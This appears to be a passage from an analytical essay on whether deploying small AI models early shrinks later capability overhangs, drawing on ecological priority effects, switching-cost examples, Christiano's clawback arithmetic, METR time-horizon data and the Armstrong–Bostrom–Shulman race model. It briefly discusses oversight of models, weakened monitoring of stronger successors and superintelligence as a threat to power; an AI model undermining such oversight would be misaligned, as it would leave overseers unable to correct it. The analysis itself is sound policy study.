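The fitter species wins regardless of which arrived first, unless the two are nearly equal in fitness or the early one has changed the habitat strongly in its own favour. In those cases, early arrival decides the outcome.

The grassland experiment showed a similar limit, with priority effects weakening only when the latecomer was better than the early plant at taking up resources and growing fast. Van Steijn and colleagues also found that legumes suffered least from arriving late, perhaps because they can take nitrogen from the air and so depend less on what is left in the soil. The effect varied among bacteria in honeybee guts too, where 17 of 19 strains did worse as latecomers but one was only marginally affected, according to *Priority effects drive strain-level community composition of honeybee gut microbiota*.

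For AI, f is the difference in usefulness between a small model and a later, stronger system. The argument for early deployment is about systems much stronger than today's, so f is large by assumption. A stronger system may also resemble a legume, because its developer can supply its own chips and money and because the system can do work that small models never attempted. Small models would keep their niches only if years of use had changed those niches greatly in their favour.

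Fukami notes that early arrivals must also fill or change their niches before the others come. If a hospital needs two years to reorganise its records around a small model and a much better one comes out after six months, the hospital will probably finish the project with the better model. Software is also easier to remove than an established plant, because its owner can replace it at any time.

### Using up, hardening and locking in

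A small model could keep stronger models from taking over a task by using up whatever makes the task worth doing. People could also make the task harder to take over by repairing software and improving their monitoring while the small model does it. Or contracts, habits and technical standards could lock the small model in.

Some tasks offer only a limited amount of work or profit. If small models have already translated a library's old catalogues, or traded on a market's obvious pricing errors until they disappeared, a stronger model will have less left to do there. But most paid work keeps coming. Customers will ask more questions tomorrow, no matter how many a small model answers today, and the company can choose a different model to answer them.

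Small models leave less for stronger models to save on the tasks they already do. Suppose a department costs $10 million a year, and a small model brings the cost down to $4 million. A stronger model can then save at most $4 million, which is 60% less than the $10 million it could have saved if it had come first. This is a good argument for premise 3, and the smaller savings also reduce the reward for being first, which premise 2 is about. But the argument covers only work that small models can do, and the most valuable work for a much stronger system is likely to be work they can't do, such as difficult research or the development of AI itself.

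Hardening is more durable. If a small model finds a flaw in payment software and engineers fix it, nobody can exploit that flaw again, even with a stronger model. Drexler points out that some operating systems already have mathematically provable security guarantees. A correct proof holds however capable the attacker is, but it covers only the specific properties proved.

A stronger system will probably find flaws that small models miss. Suppose it could exploit 100 flaws in a company's software, and small models find 60 of them first. The other 40 remain, and an intruder may need only one. Hardening the software removes most of the danger only if small models find nearly all the serious flaws, or if engineers use the models to rebuild the software in ways that eliminate whole classes of flaws. Attackers can use small models too, which makes the net effect harder to judge.

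Limits on what a model may do also carry over to its successor. If a shop requires a person to approve any refund above $50, that rule can apply unchanged to the next model. Monitoring carries over less reliably. Staff who have watched a small model for years know its usual mistakes, such as mixing up order numbers. A stronger model may make fewer of these mistakes but also make subtler ones that nobody has learned to look for.

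Lock-in is the weakest of the three. A contract may delay a change of model, but many customers sign with a software supplier, which can change the model behind its product. Employees get used to the screen they work with, but it can look the same after the model changes. Technical standards make replacement easier because they are meant to let products from different suppliers work together. Years of building around a common interface therefore make it easier to adopt any model that can use that interface, including one much stronger than the original.

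### Replacing one model with another

Microsoft is a current example. In an interview quoted in *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026), its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company uses a common "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools and carries out its instructions, across several products. Microsoft trains its own models in this harness by default, but the harness can also run OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight models. Customers can take an open-weight model, adjust it with their own data and put it into Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

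Nadella has a commercial reason to present models as interchangeable, because Microsoft sells the software around them. Thompson, who writes about the technology business, had argued six months earlier that the model and the harness work best when one company designs both. He attributed much of Claude Opus 4.5's success to changes in the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If he was right, customers would find it hard to switch to another company's model, and Anthropic and OpenAI would earn more than suppliers of interchangeable models.

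Thompson has since become less sure. His main example of the value of combining model and harness was Microsoft, which had built a new package for businesses around Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Nadella then said the arrangement was temporary, though the change took a while to reach Microsoft's products. Thompson also built his own harness, which he found very difficult but possible.

Even if Thompson's earlier view is correct, it gives little support to premise 3. A close fit between model and harness ties customers to one developer and keeps out its rivals, but that developer can still replace its own model with a stronger one. Someone locked into Anthropic's tools would get Anthropic's next model sooner than anybody else.

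Integrating a small model can make it cheaper to bring in a stronger one later. In an invented example, a retailer spends nine months and $500,000 connecting a small model to its order database, refund system and customer records. Its engineers write the rules the model must follow and collect 2,000 old conversations for testing. The model then saves the company $30,000 a month. Later, a stronger model comes out that would save $40,000 a month because it can also handle complaints that the small one passes to staff.

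The engineers switch the system to the new model, rerun the 2,000 test conversations and rewrite a few instructions. This takes two weeks and costs $25,000. If the retailer had never used a small model, it would have had to build the whole system first.

| | No model in place | Small model in place |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of bringing in the stronger model | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Time needed | Nine months | Two weeks |
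| Extra saving each month | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Months to recover the cost | 12.5 | 2.5 |

The small model has cut the stronger model's extra value by 75%, as advocates of early deployment would hope. But it has also cut the cost of entry by 95%, so the retailer has more reason to switch quickly. The payback period would stay at 12.5 months only if the stronger model saved just $2,000 a month more than the small one. The small model would then have to save $38,000 a month, nearly as much as its successor. This matches the ecologists' condition that an early arrival with little other protection survives only if it is almost as good as the newcomer.

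Different numbers would give different results. Switching would cost more in a hospital where a regulator had to approve each new model, or in a factory where a mistake could injure someone. A company might also have fitted the small model so closely to its own data that a general replacement performed worse at first. Early deployment slows the adoption of a stronger system whenever it reduces the extra gain from that system by a larger proportion than it reduces the cost of adopting it. This is most likely where testing and approval make up most of the cost and must be repeated for each model.

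The retailer keeps some protection after the switch. The stronger model can read the same records and issue the same refunds as the old one, still up to $50. If the stronger model had arrived first, managers with no experience might have given it far wider access. But managers might now raise the limit because the new model makes fewer mistakes, and by then the company may have let go of most of the staff who could have taken over if something went wrong.

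A change at one retailer is a small event, but a supplier that provides models to a thousand companies could upgrade all of them in one day. Without the earlier deployment, those companies would have adopted the stronger model separately, over months or years. Wide use of small models could therefore make the transition more sudden, which is the opposite of what premise 3 requires. Suppliers could reduce this risk by upgrading customers in stages, and customers could refuse automatic upgrades, but deploying small models doesn't by itself ensure that either will happen.

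### How large a jump to expect

All of this depends on how much stronger the next system is. A series of modest improvements would give companies time to adjust their controls at each step, but a very large improvement might make those controls useless.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to illustrate the danger. The change from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual from a human point of view, with no single leap, but quick by the standards of evolution. The change from pre-industrial to industrial civilisation was even quicker. Other animals had no chance to adapt meaningfully to either. If intelligence has thresholds like these, a steady series of AI systems could pass one before institutions had adjusted to earlier systems.

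Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take a different view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that general AI abilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. Part of their case is that large jumps have historically been rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve, because progress depends on solving many smaller problems, and solving one usually leaves the others in the way.

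They also cite evidence from AI that average results across many tasks are fairly predictable. One group predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Results on individual tasks are less regular, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. Two were GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test that researchers had chosen because it was hard for language models. Both followed a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute.

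Shah and colleagues consider threshold effects the most convincing argument against their view. Reasoning might at some point become coherent enough to make many new abilities possible at once. "Chain of thought", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, is a partial precedent because it starts to help only once models reach a certain size. But average performance with the technique still improves smoothly as models grow. Shah and colleagues expect threshold effects to be small, since thresholds exist in many fields where sudden progress is rare.

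The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on a sudden jump in abilities, because they hold that even gradual change can be too fast for others to adapt. Shah and colleagues do not promise that progress will be gradual in calendar time. They think AI could come to do so much of the research that progress accelerates drastically. Research effort would then rise very quickly, so abilities could improve enormously in a few months while still keeping pace with effort. A bank that needs a year to revise its controls could then be too slow, even if progress were smooth relative to research effort.

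The comparison with animals leaves out that chimpanzees could not study early humans, limit what they were allowed to do, or use human tools against them. People can do all of these with AI, at least while the systems they rely on are dependable and not too far behind the strongest ones. This is close to Drexler's position, and the disagreement is about whether defenders would have such systems in time.

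Defenders benefit here if their models are easy to replace. A bank that can change models in two weeks can keep its fraud checks close to the frontier. But this is a reason to upgrade often and give defenders strong models. A bank that still relied on the small model it installed three years earlier would benefit little.

Wide deployment can also produce jumps in capability. Shah and colleagues warn that someone outside a company could discover a way of using its models that makes them much more capable without retraining. If the method needed only ordinary access, users everywhere would gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety. A more widely deployed model would already be connected to more accounts, records and payment systems when that happened.

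## Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

Deploying small models widely brings in money and attention that can make a much stronger system arrive sooner. Supporters of early deployment reply that progress made early leaves less to be made later. If so, progress would slow just before the stronger system arrives, and people would regain some of the lost time when they can make better use of it.

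Premise 4 relies on this reply, which is plausible for kinds of software that developers have neglected. It is weaker for research on efficiency, which small models depend on. For chips, the effect is probably the opposite. Measured progress has also sped up since 2023.

### Altman's preferred combination

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), a statement by Sam Altman, sets out the company's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to release a series of increasingly powerful systems. It thought people would adjust better to gradual change because they could see the benefits and harms for themselves, adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI added that the harms of deployment might one day outweigh the benefits, in which case it would change its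 plans significantly.

AGI could come soon or late, and takeoff could be slow or fast. Altman also wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" (timelines are the time left until AGI). He argued that if AGI came soon, companies would find it easier to coordinate, and takeoff would probably be slower because there would be less of a compute overhang. A slower takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

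In 2023 two writers from outside OpenAI made the strongest case they could for short timelines with a slow takeoff, though they didn't fully accept it. They conceded that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be safer still, because the world would have just as much time during the takeoff and more time before it. They favoured short timelines only because they thought a slow takeoff was more likely if AGI came soon.

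Part of their reasoning was that only a handful of companies were at the frontier in 2023, all of them Western and most openly concerned about the risks. They also thought the compute overhang was small compared with what it could become. Better chips, a rush of investment or the end of a ban on large training runs could each make a lot more compute available at once. Finally, they thought a month during takeoff would be more useful than a month before it, because safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems and governments tend to regulate things they have already seen.

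One reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company could bring AGI forward without making takeoff any slower. Another reader, responding to Altman's statement, pointed out that if AGI came within a few years, developers could still buy many more chips, so the overhang might be large. Under Shulman and Sandberg's distinction, an early arrival means a small overhang if hardware is what limits AGI, but not if existing hardware is already more than enough.

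The blogger Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, guessed at the reasoning behind the compute part of the claim. People could probably cope with an AI that had an IQ of 200, and could learn a lot from studying it, but they might not cope with one that had an IQ of 1,000, so they should want as long as possible between the two. If researchers have already found most of the good algorithms when the first AI arrives, only bigger computers will make AI much smarter, and those take time to build and are hard to hide. Otherwise, the first AI might find the remaining algorithms itself and improve before anyone noticed.

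Alexander doubted that this justified moving fast. Giving up time now would have to gain time later, that later time would have to be much more valuable, and companies and governments would have to use it well. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, told Alexander that they were already fully occupied with existing models. One thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

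Alexander also noted that a company that wanted gradual adjustment would release one system, wait for society to adapt, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

### A day now for half a day later

Paul Christiano put numbers on the trade in 2023. Suppose developers bring progress forward by one day, so the world loses a day now. Progress is then slower later than it would have been, and c days come back. Here c is the clawback, not the compute that one copy needs. If each later day is worth v times as much as a day now, the net value of the trade, in present days, is

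cv − 1

Christiano guessed that c was 0.5 and v was 2, which makes the trade break even. He was sympathetic to values of c from 0 to 0.9, and he thought v could be much higher than 2, especially for work on policy. With v at 4 and c at 0.5, the world would gain the equivalent of one present day.

| Clawback c | How much sooner the stronger system arrives | v needed to break even | Net value if v is 2 |
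|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 days | 1.1 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 days | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 days | 10 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 1 day | No value is enough | −1 |

When c is zero, no time comes back, so the trade loses a day however valuable later time would have been.

Christiano illustrated the idea with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guessed that if someone had built it in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level in about 2018. The head start would have shrunk from ten years to five, so slower progress later would have cancelled half of it. People would also have had eight years between GPT-3 and models at the 2023 level, instead of three. He thought the world would probably have been better off.

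But Christiano thought this was no longer true in 2023. He thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, and that the clawback only made it less harmful than it looked. He leaned towards thinking better agents were good overall, but he was unsure, and he still strongly discouraged people from speeding up agents as a way to make AI safer.

### Why chips are different

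Some of the speed gained now is lost later because companies have to build chips, train researchers and turn models into products, and that work takes time no matter how impressive AI looks.

Gan's model of AI companies shows how large the effect could be. In its scenario, a company's compute quadruples in a year, which doubles its research speed, not counting any help from better AI. Work that takes a day now would take half a day a year from now. If the stronger system is one year away, doing a day's research early therefore brings that system forward by only half a day, and c is 0.5. If the system is two years away, c is 0.75, and if it is six months away, c is about 0.3.

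This assumes that chips keep arriving on the old schedule. Suppose that each day of research brought forward also brings the chip supply forward by m days, because customers' money pays for hardware. For a system one year away, the clawback becomes

c = (1 − m)/2

If m is 1, everything happens a day earlier and no time is regained later. If m is 2, c is −0.5, so the world loses a day now and another half day later, when time is worth more. A higher v increases the loss, with a net value of −2 when v is 2 and −3 when v is 4.

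This result fits Christiano's general rule that the clawback must average zero over all kinds of progress, because bringing everything forward by a day brings the end point forward by exactly a day. If the clawback is positive for some kinds of progress, it must be negative for others. He thought it was probably positive for all software progress and for spending specific to machine learning, and well below zero for more and better chips. In Gan's model, moving only the chip supply forward by a day makes almost no difference to AI today but brings the stronger system half a day closer.

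Buying existing chips uses up an overhang, while paying for new factories can create one. Christiano argued that if AI companies had bought every available chip in 2023, they could have trained bigger models the next year. Further growth would have required TSMC to make more chips, and then new factories, with each step slower than the last.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the overhang argument an excuse for OpenAI to rush ahead. They say on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Altman showed the argument was hollow by rushing to build far more computing hardware.

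The overhang argument implies fairly clearly that developers should avoid adding to the stock of chips, though it can be sound even if the people making it ignore this. OpenAI could reply that its new data centres will be busy, but their owners could still move the chips to a stronger system. The same objection applies to small models whenever revenue from them pays for chips that nobody would otherwise have made.

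### What small models speed up

Christiano's estimate of 0.5 was for agent software, the programs that let a language model work through a task in steps. He worried that companies were spending billions on larger models and perhaps only millions on agents. A little extra money could then produce a large improvement, and somebody would eventually spend it. Work on agents in 2023 would mostly use up easy gains that companies would otherwise have made quickly a few years later. He thought this argument was stronger for agents than for making models more efficient or buying hardware.

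Small models depend heavily on efficiency, a field that already gets a lot of attention. Better algorithms have helped cut the price of a given level of performance very quickly. By Christiano's reasoning, such a field has a low clawback because spending on it has less room to grow.

Agents are no longer neglected either. By 2026, coding agents were one of the main things Anthropic's customers were paying for, so Christiano's most favourable case is weaker now than when he made it.

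Deploying small models speeds up several kinds of progress at once, so the overall clawback depends on how much each kind contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clawback is 0.5 for agent software, 0.2 for efficiency and −0.7 for chips. If the three count equally, the overall clawback is zero. If 40% of a deployment programme's effect on progress comes through agent software, 40% through efficiency and 20% through chips, it is 0.14, and a later day would have to be worth about seven present days for the programme to break even. If agent software and chips each account for 30% and efficiency stays at 40%, the clawback falls to 0.02, and a later day would have to be worth 50 present days.

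Some deployment hardly speeds up progress. A hospital that runs an existing open-weight model on computers it already owns doesn't invent or buy anything. The project costs the world no time now, so a later slowdown has no lost time to give back, and the clawback argument gives no reason for or against it. The project has to be justified by what the hospital's staff learn from it.

### Doubts about the model

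Staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had listed the overhang argument as one of several they considered dangerous. When Christiano defended a version of it, they agreed with him that faster progress had become harmful, but said the change came with GPT-2, the model before GPT-3.

Christiano and Conjecture disagreed mainly about whether the field was bound to develop as it did. In Christiano's model, faster progress means reaching the same place sooner. Conjecture thought that large, general language models were partly an accident of history, and that researchers might have taken a safer route, such as dividing problems into parts and giving each part to a smaller network. In this view, GPT-2 and GPT-3 set the field's direction by making it widely known that bigger models work better. A single number for the clawback leaves out this harm because it measures only days, not which kind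 of AI people spend them building.

Wide use of small models might help a little here if it drew research towards small, specialised systems. But most small language models are general models made with much the same methods as large ones, so using them more is unlikely to change the direction of research much.

A researcher at AI Impacts had a different doubt, based on how other technologies have developed. Suppose a technology improves by 20% a year, and an unusual advance puts it a further 20% ahead. If progress follows an underlying trend, the technology might improve by only about 10% in each of the next two years. It would then be where it would have been anyway, so the clawback would be complete. If there is no such trend, the technology keeps improving by 20% a year and stays a year ahead for good, so the clawback is zero.

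The researcher looked at data on AI and other technologies and found no sign that large advances were followed by slower progress, which points to a clawback of zero. The researcher called the work very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. Most of the trends were roughly exponential, so they provide little evidence about technologies that are close to running out of improvements. The researcher's best guess was still that Christiano was right.

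### Progress since 2023

If the surge of investment after ChatGPT had used up the easy gains, progress might have slowed by now. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks progress using a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

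METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold rise in a year.

The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) attributed much of it to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers had been increasing the compute for this stage very quickly from a low base. The post predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the compute budget. In November 2026 the pace was still about tenfold a year, the rate given in the post.

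The doubling time doesn't depend much on how METR measures human effort. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to account for failed human attempts and rough time estimates. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of more than two. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

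Data from inside companies suggests less progress than benchmark scores do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied.

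Models are also weak at research judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The acceleration is clearest on tasks that a computer can score.

A second set of figures concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures the model's prediction error, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

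Not all other measures show the same jump. METR's researchers noted in December that two broader capability indexes had stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, when reasoning models appeared. The exception was a programming test that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools.

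### Why the record does not settle the question

The clawback argument predicts that progress will be slower than it would have been without the early speed-up, but we can't observe what would have happened without it. If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT and investors had stayed cautious until 2025, companies might then have bought chips and tried reinforcement learning all at once, and time horizons might now be doubling every two months. Alternatively, the whole field might be two years behind and improving at the old pace. The measured doubling time of 3.6 months is compatible with both possibilities.

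The record still counts somewhat against a large clawback, because used-up ideas and stretched budgets should eventually slow progress. Suppose someone starts out thinking that c is equally likely to be 0.5 or zero, and that a slowdown by late 2026 had a 50% chance if c is 0.5 and a 20% chance if c is zero. Seeing no slowdown should raise their confidence in zero only modestly, from 50% to about 62%. This result depends on the chances of a slowdown, which are invented for this example.

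The details of OpenAI's jump may even support part of the overhang argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress then came from later stages of training. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Once OpenAI solved the scaling problem, it could apply two years of research at once and use the spare compute that had built up.

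If gw is right, this was a small overhang of the kind described in premises 1 and 2, and OpenAI used it up within months. The loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year over the four years from late 2022, roughly double the early rate and far below the recent one. Solving the problem in 2024 would have spread the same gains over a longer period, much as Christiano's model implies. But the overhang consisted of unused research on large models, so OpenAI could have deployed any number of small models without reducing it.

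The jump may also be partly a measurement error, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the jump.

A comparison between companies gives less support to the clawback. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up only once, and nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

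OpenAI's rate of progress appears to have stayed roughly constant after 2024, though the data are sparse. If the easy gains from reinforcement learning were limited, OpenAI should have slowed down first. But two years may be too short to tell, and new advances could have replaced the old ones as they ran out.

### When AI does the research

AI now does a growing share of AI research, so faster progress now could speed up later progress instead of slowing it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to study this effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

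METR's best estimate is a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these conclusions properly. The conclusions also conflict with nostalgebraist's explanation, which attributes most of the acceleration to reinforcement learning.

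This feedback alone does not make c negative. If the pace of research depended only on how good AI already was, a one-day lead today would stay a one-day lead, and the clawback c would be zero. It becomes negative when the progress brought forward helps research more than an average day's progress would.

Suppose a much stronger system is 1,000 days of research away and the supply of chips is constant. A company brings progress forward by one day, which leaves 999. The new work includes a research tool that makes each remaining day 0.1% more productive. The remaining 999 days of work then take about 998 days, so the stronger system arrives two days sooner. The world has lost one day now and another later, so c is −1. If a later day is worth two present days, the net value is −3.

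Faster research also leaves less time for the chip supply to grow, and that growth produces the clawback in Gan's model. The value of c falls from 0.5 with a year to go to 0.16 with three months to go. A later day would then have to be worth more than six present days for the trade to break even. Time might well be that valuable so close to the end, but the world would have to use it well, as Alexander warned.

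In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour raises the total research effort, and the extra effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's results greatly strengthen the case for the first stage, because a moderate improvement in AI led to a big increase in useful labour. He is less sure about the second, because researchers need chips to run experiments. A chip shortage hasn't prevented a doubling of speed so far, but it could still hold them back later. He is also unsure whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research.

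Small models probably add little to the first stage. The most useful research assistants are a company's strongest models, some of which it may not have released. A small model deployed to sort invoices does not design training runs, and running a million copies might not change that. Even frontier models are weak at choosing what to investigate, and small models are likely to be worse.

Small models could matter more at the second stage because they save compute. If a new method lets a small model match a larger one, researchers can often use the same method to run experiments with less compute, which would ease any shortage of chips for research. A company that moves customers from a large model to a small one also frees chips. It could give those chips to its best research agents the same week, so the small model would speed up frontier progress even if it did no research itself.

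## Does early diffusion calm races or start them?

A race between AI developers is dangerous when each of them can get ahead by skipping safety work. According to premise 2, a large overhang raises the prize for being first, which makes the race fiercer. Advocates of early deployment hope to shrink that prize. If small models already do much of the world's work, the first company to build a much stronger system will gain less and have less reason to skip safety work.

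But wide use also shows investors and rivals that AI makes money, which can bring more developers into the race. Companies sped up their plans after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and kept raising their spending after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in 2025. However, neither was a small model well below the frontier, and much of the faster development and higher spending would probably have happened anyway.

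### A smaller prize or more racers

Suppose five developers are each trying to be first to build a much stronger system, and being first is worth 100 to each of them (the numbers here are invented). If hardly anyone else has useful AI, the winner takes most of the market and each loser ends up with 20. If cheap AI is already in use everywhere, the losers keep their customers and tools, and each ends up with 60. The gap between winning and losing is then 40 instead of 80. A developer that would have skipped six months of testing when the gap was 80 might do the testing when it is only 40.

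The losers keep 60 only if their customers stay after the stronger system arrives, and many may leave because companies can often replace a small model within weeks. The prize also stays large if the next system gives its owner decisive power. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz discusses a plan for countries to deter each other from building superintelligence, and treats the imminent arrival of superintelligence as a threat to the power of everyone who isn't building it. A country with millions of small models would then be nearly as exposed as one with none, and its government would have almost as much reason to race.

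Successful products can draw new companies into the race. If a start-up earns $50 million a year from a small model that answers customers' questions, investors may fund five imitators, and one of those may use its money and staff to try to build a frontier model. Established companies may also release their own models sooner to avoid losing customers. Mowshowitz warns of a similar effect between countries, saying that if one raced openly for superintelligence, a rival would be forced to do the same, even if it hadn't been trying very hard before.

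### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out how much safety competing teams would give up. Bostrom and Shulman also helped develop the idea of a hardware overhang.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level p between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The winner is the team with the highest score, where

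score = capability − p

The winner's AI works as intended with probability p and causes a disaster with probability 1 − p. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, while teams' capabilities can differ by up to ten. If µ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on how much precaution each team takes.

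Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the equilibrium is

p = µ/(en)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives p = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

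With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the same cut loses a team only 0.002 and is worth making. The teams keep cutting until p reaches 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The race is usually more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. The strongest team then always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a narrow lead means few precautions. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If the leader took more precautions than that, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own enough to overtake.

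The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams can occasionally lower the chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and they are less likely to win against many others. This matters only when capability strongly affects who wins. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

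### What wide use would change in the model

The case for early deployment depends mainly on the idea that it reduces enmity (e). In the earlier example, a loser's outcome improves from 20 to 60 on a scale where winning is worth 100, so e falls from 0.8 to 0.4. With five teams, µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, that lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%. The idea has some support, because Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity.

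Wide use may also increase the number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI. A company that makes small models for hospitals could become one of these teams, though a hospital that just runs such a model isn't one. If the number of teams doubled to ten, the chance of disaster would be back at 75%, even with e at 0.4.

Diffusion could also lower µ by making developers more alike. If they all start from the same open-weight model and published methods, their capabilities will differ less, and skipping precautions will more often decide who wins. This is close to Bostrom's worry that openness would leave competitors too evenly matched to slow down for safety. In the example, eight teams and a µ of 0.8 would also cancel the whole benefit of the lower e.

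Finally, developers can learn where their rivals stand from products and public test scores. In the model, with two teams and e at 0.5, going from complete ignorance to complete knowledge raises the chance of disaster from zero to 42%. Small models probably add little to this knowledge, since they reveal less about a company's best system than a frontier release does.

The model leaves out customers and regulators, who can punish a developer for an unsafe product. Wide use gives developers more customers to lose, which could make them more careful. The model also treats the race as a single contest, whereas real developers compete over successive releases and can respond to each other's choices. Its percentages therefore aren't forecasts, but it shows that other factors can fairly easily outweigh the effect of a smaller prize.

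### Why the leader can stay ahead

The prize would shrink most if diffusion eliminated the leader's advantage, but Pilz and colleagues explain why it often doesn't. Through what they call the access effect, more efficient training lets more developers afford to reach a given level of performance. The cost of training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

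But the same improvement lets every developer get more from a fixed budget (the performance effect). As an invented example, suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training, a follower spends $10 million, and efficiency rises tenfold a year. After two years, the follower can build what the leader built at the start, but the leader's $1 billion also buys a hundred times as much as it did then, so the leader is still two years ahead.

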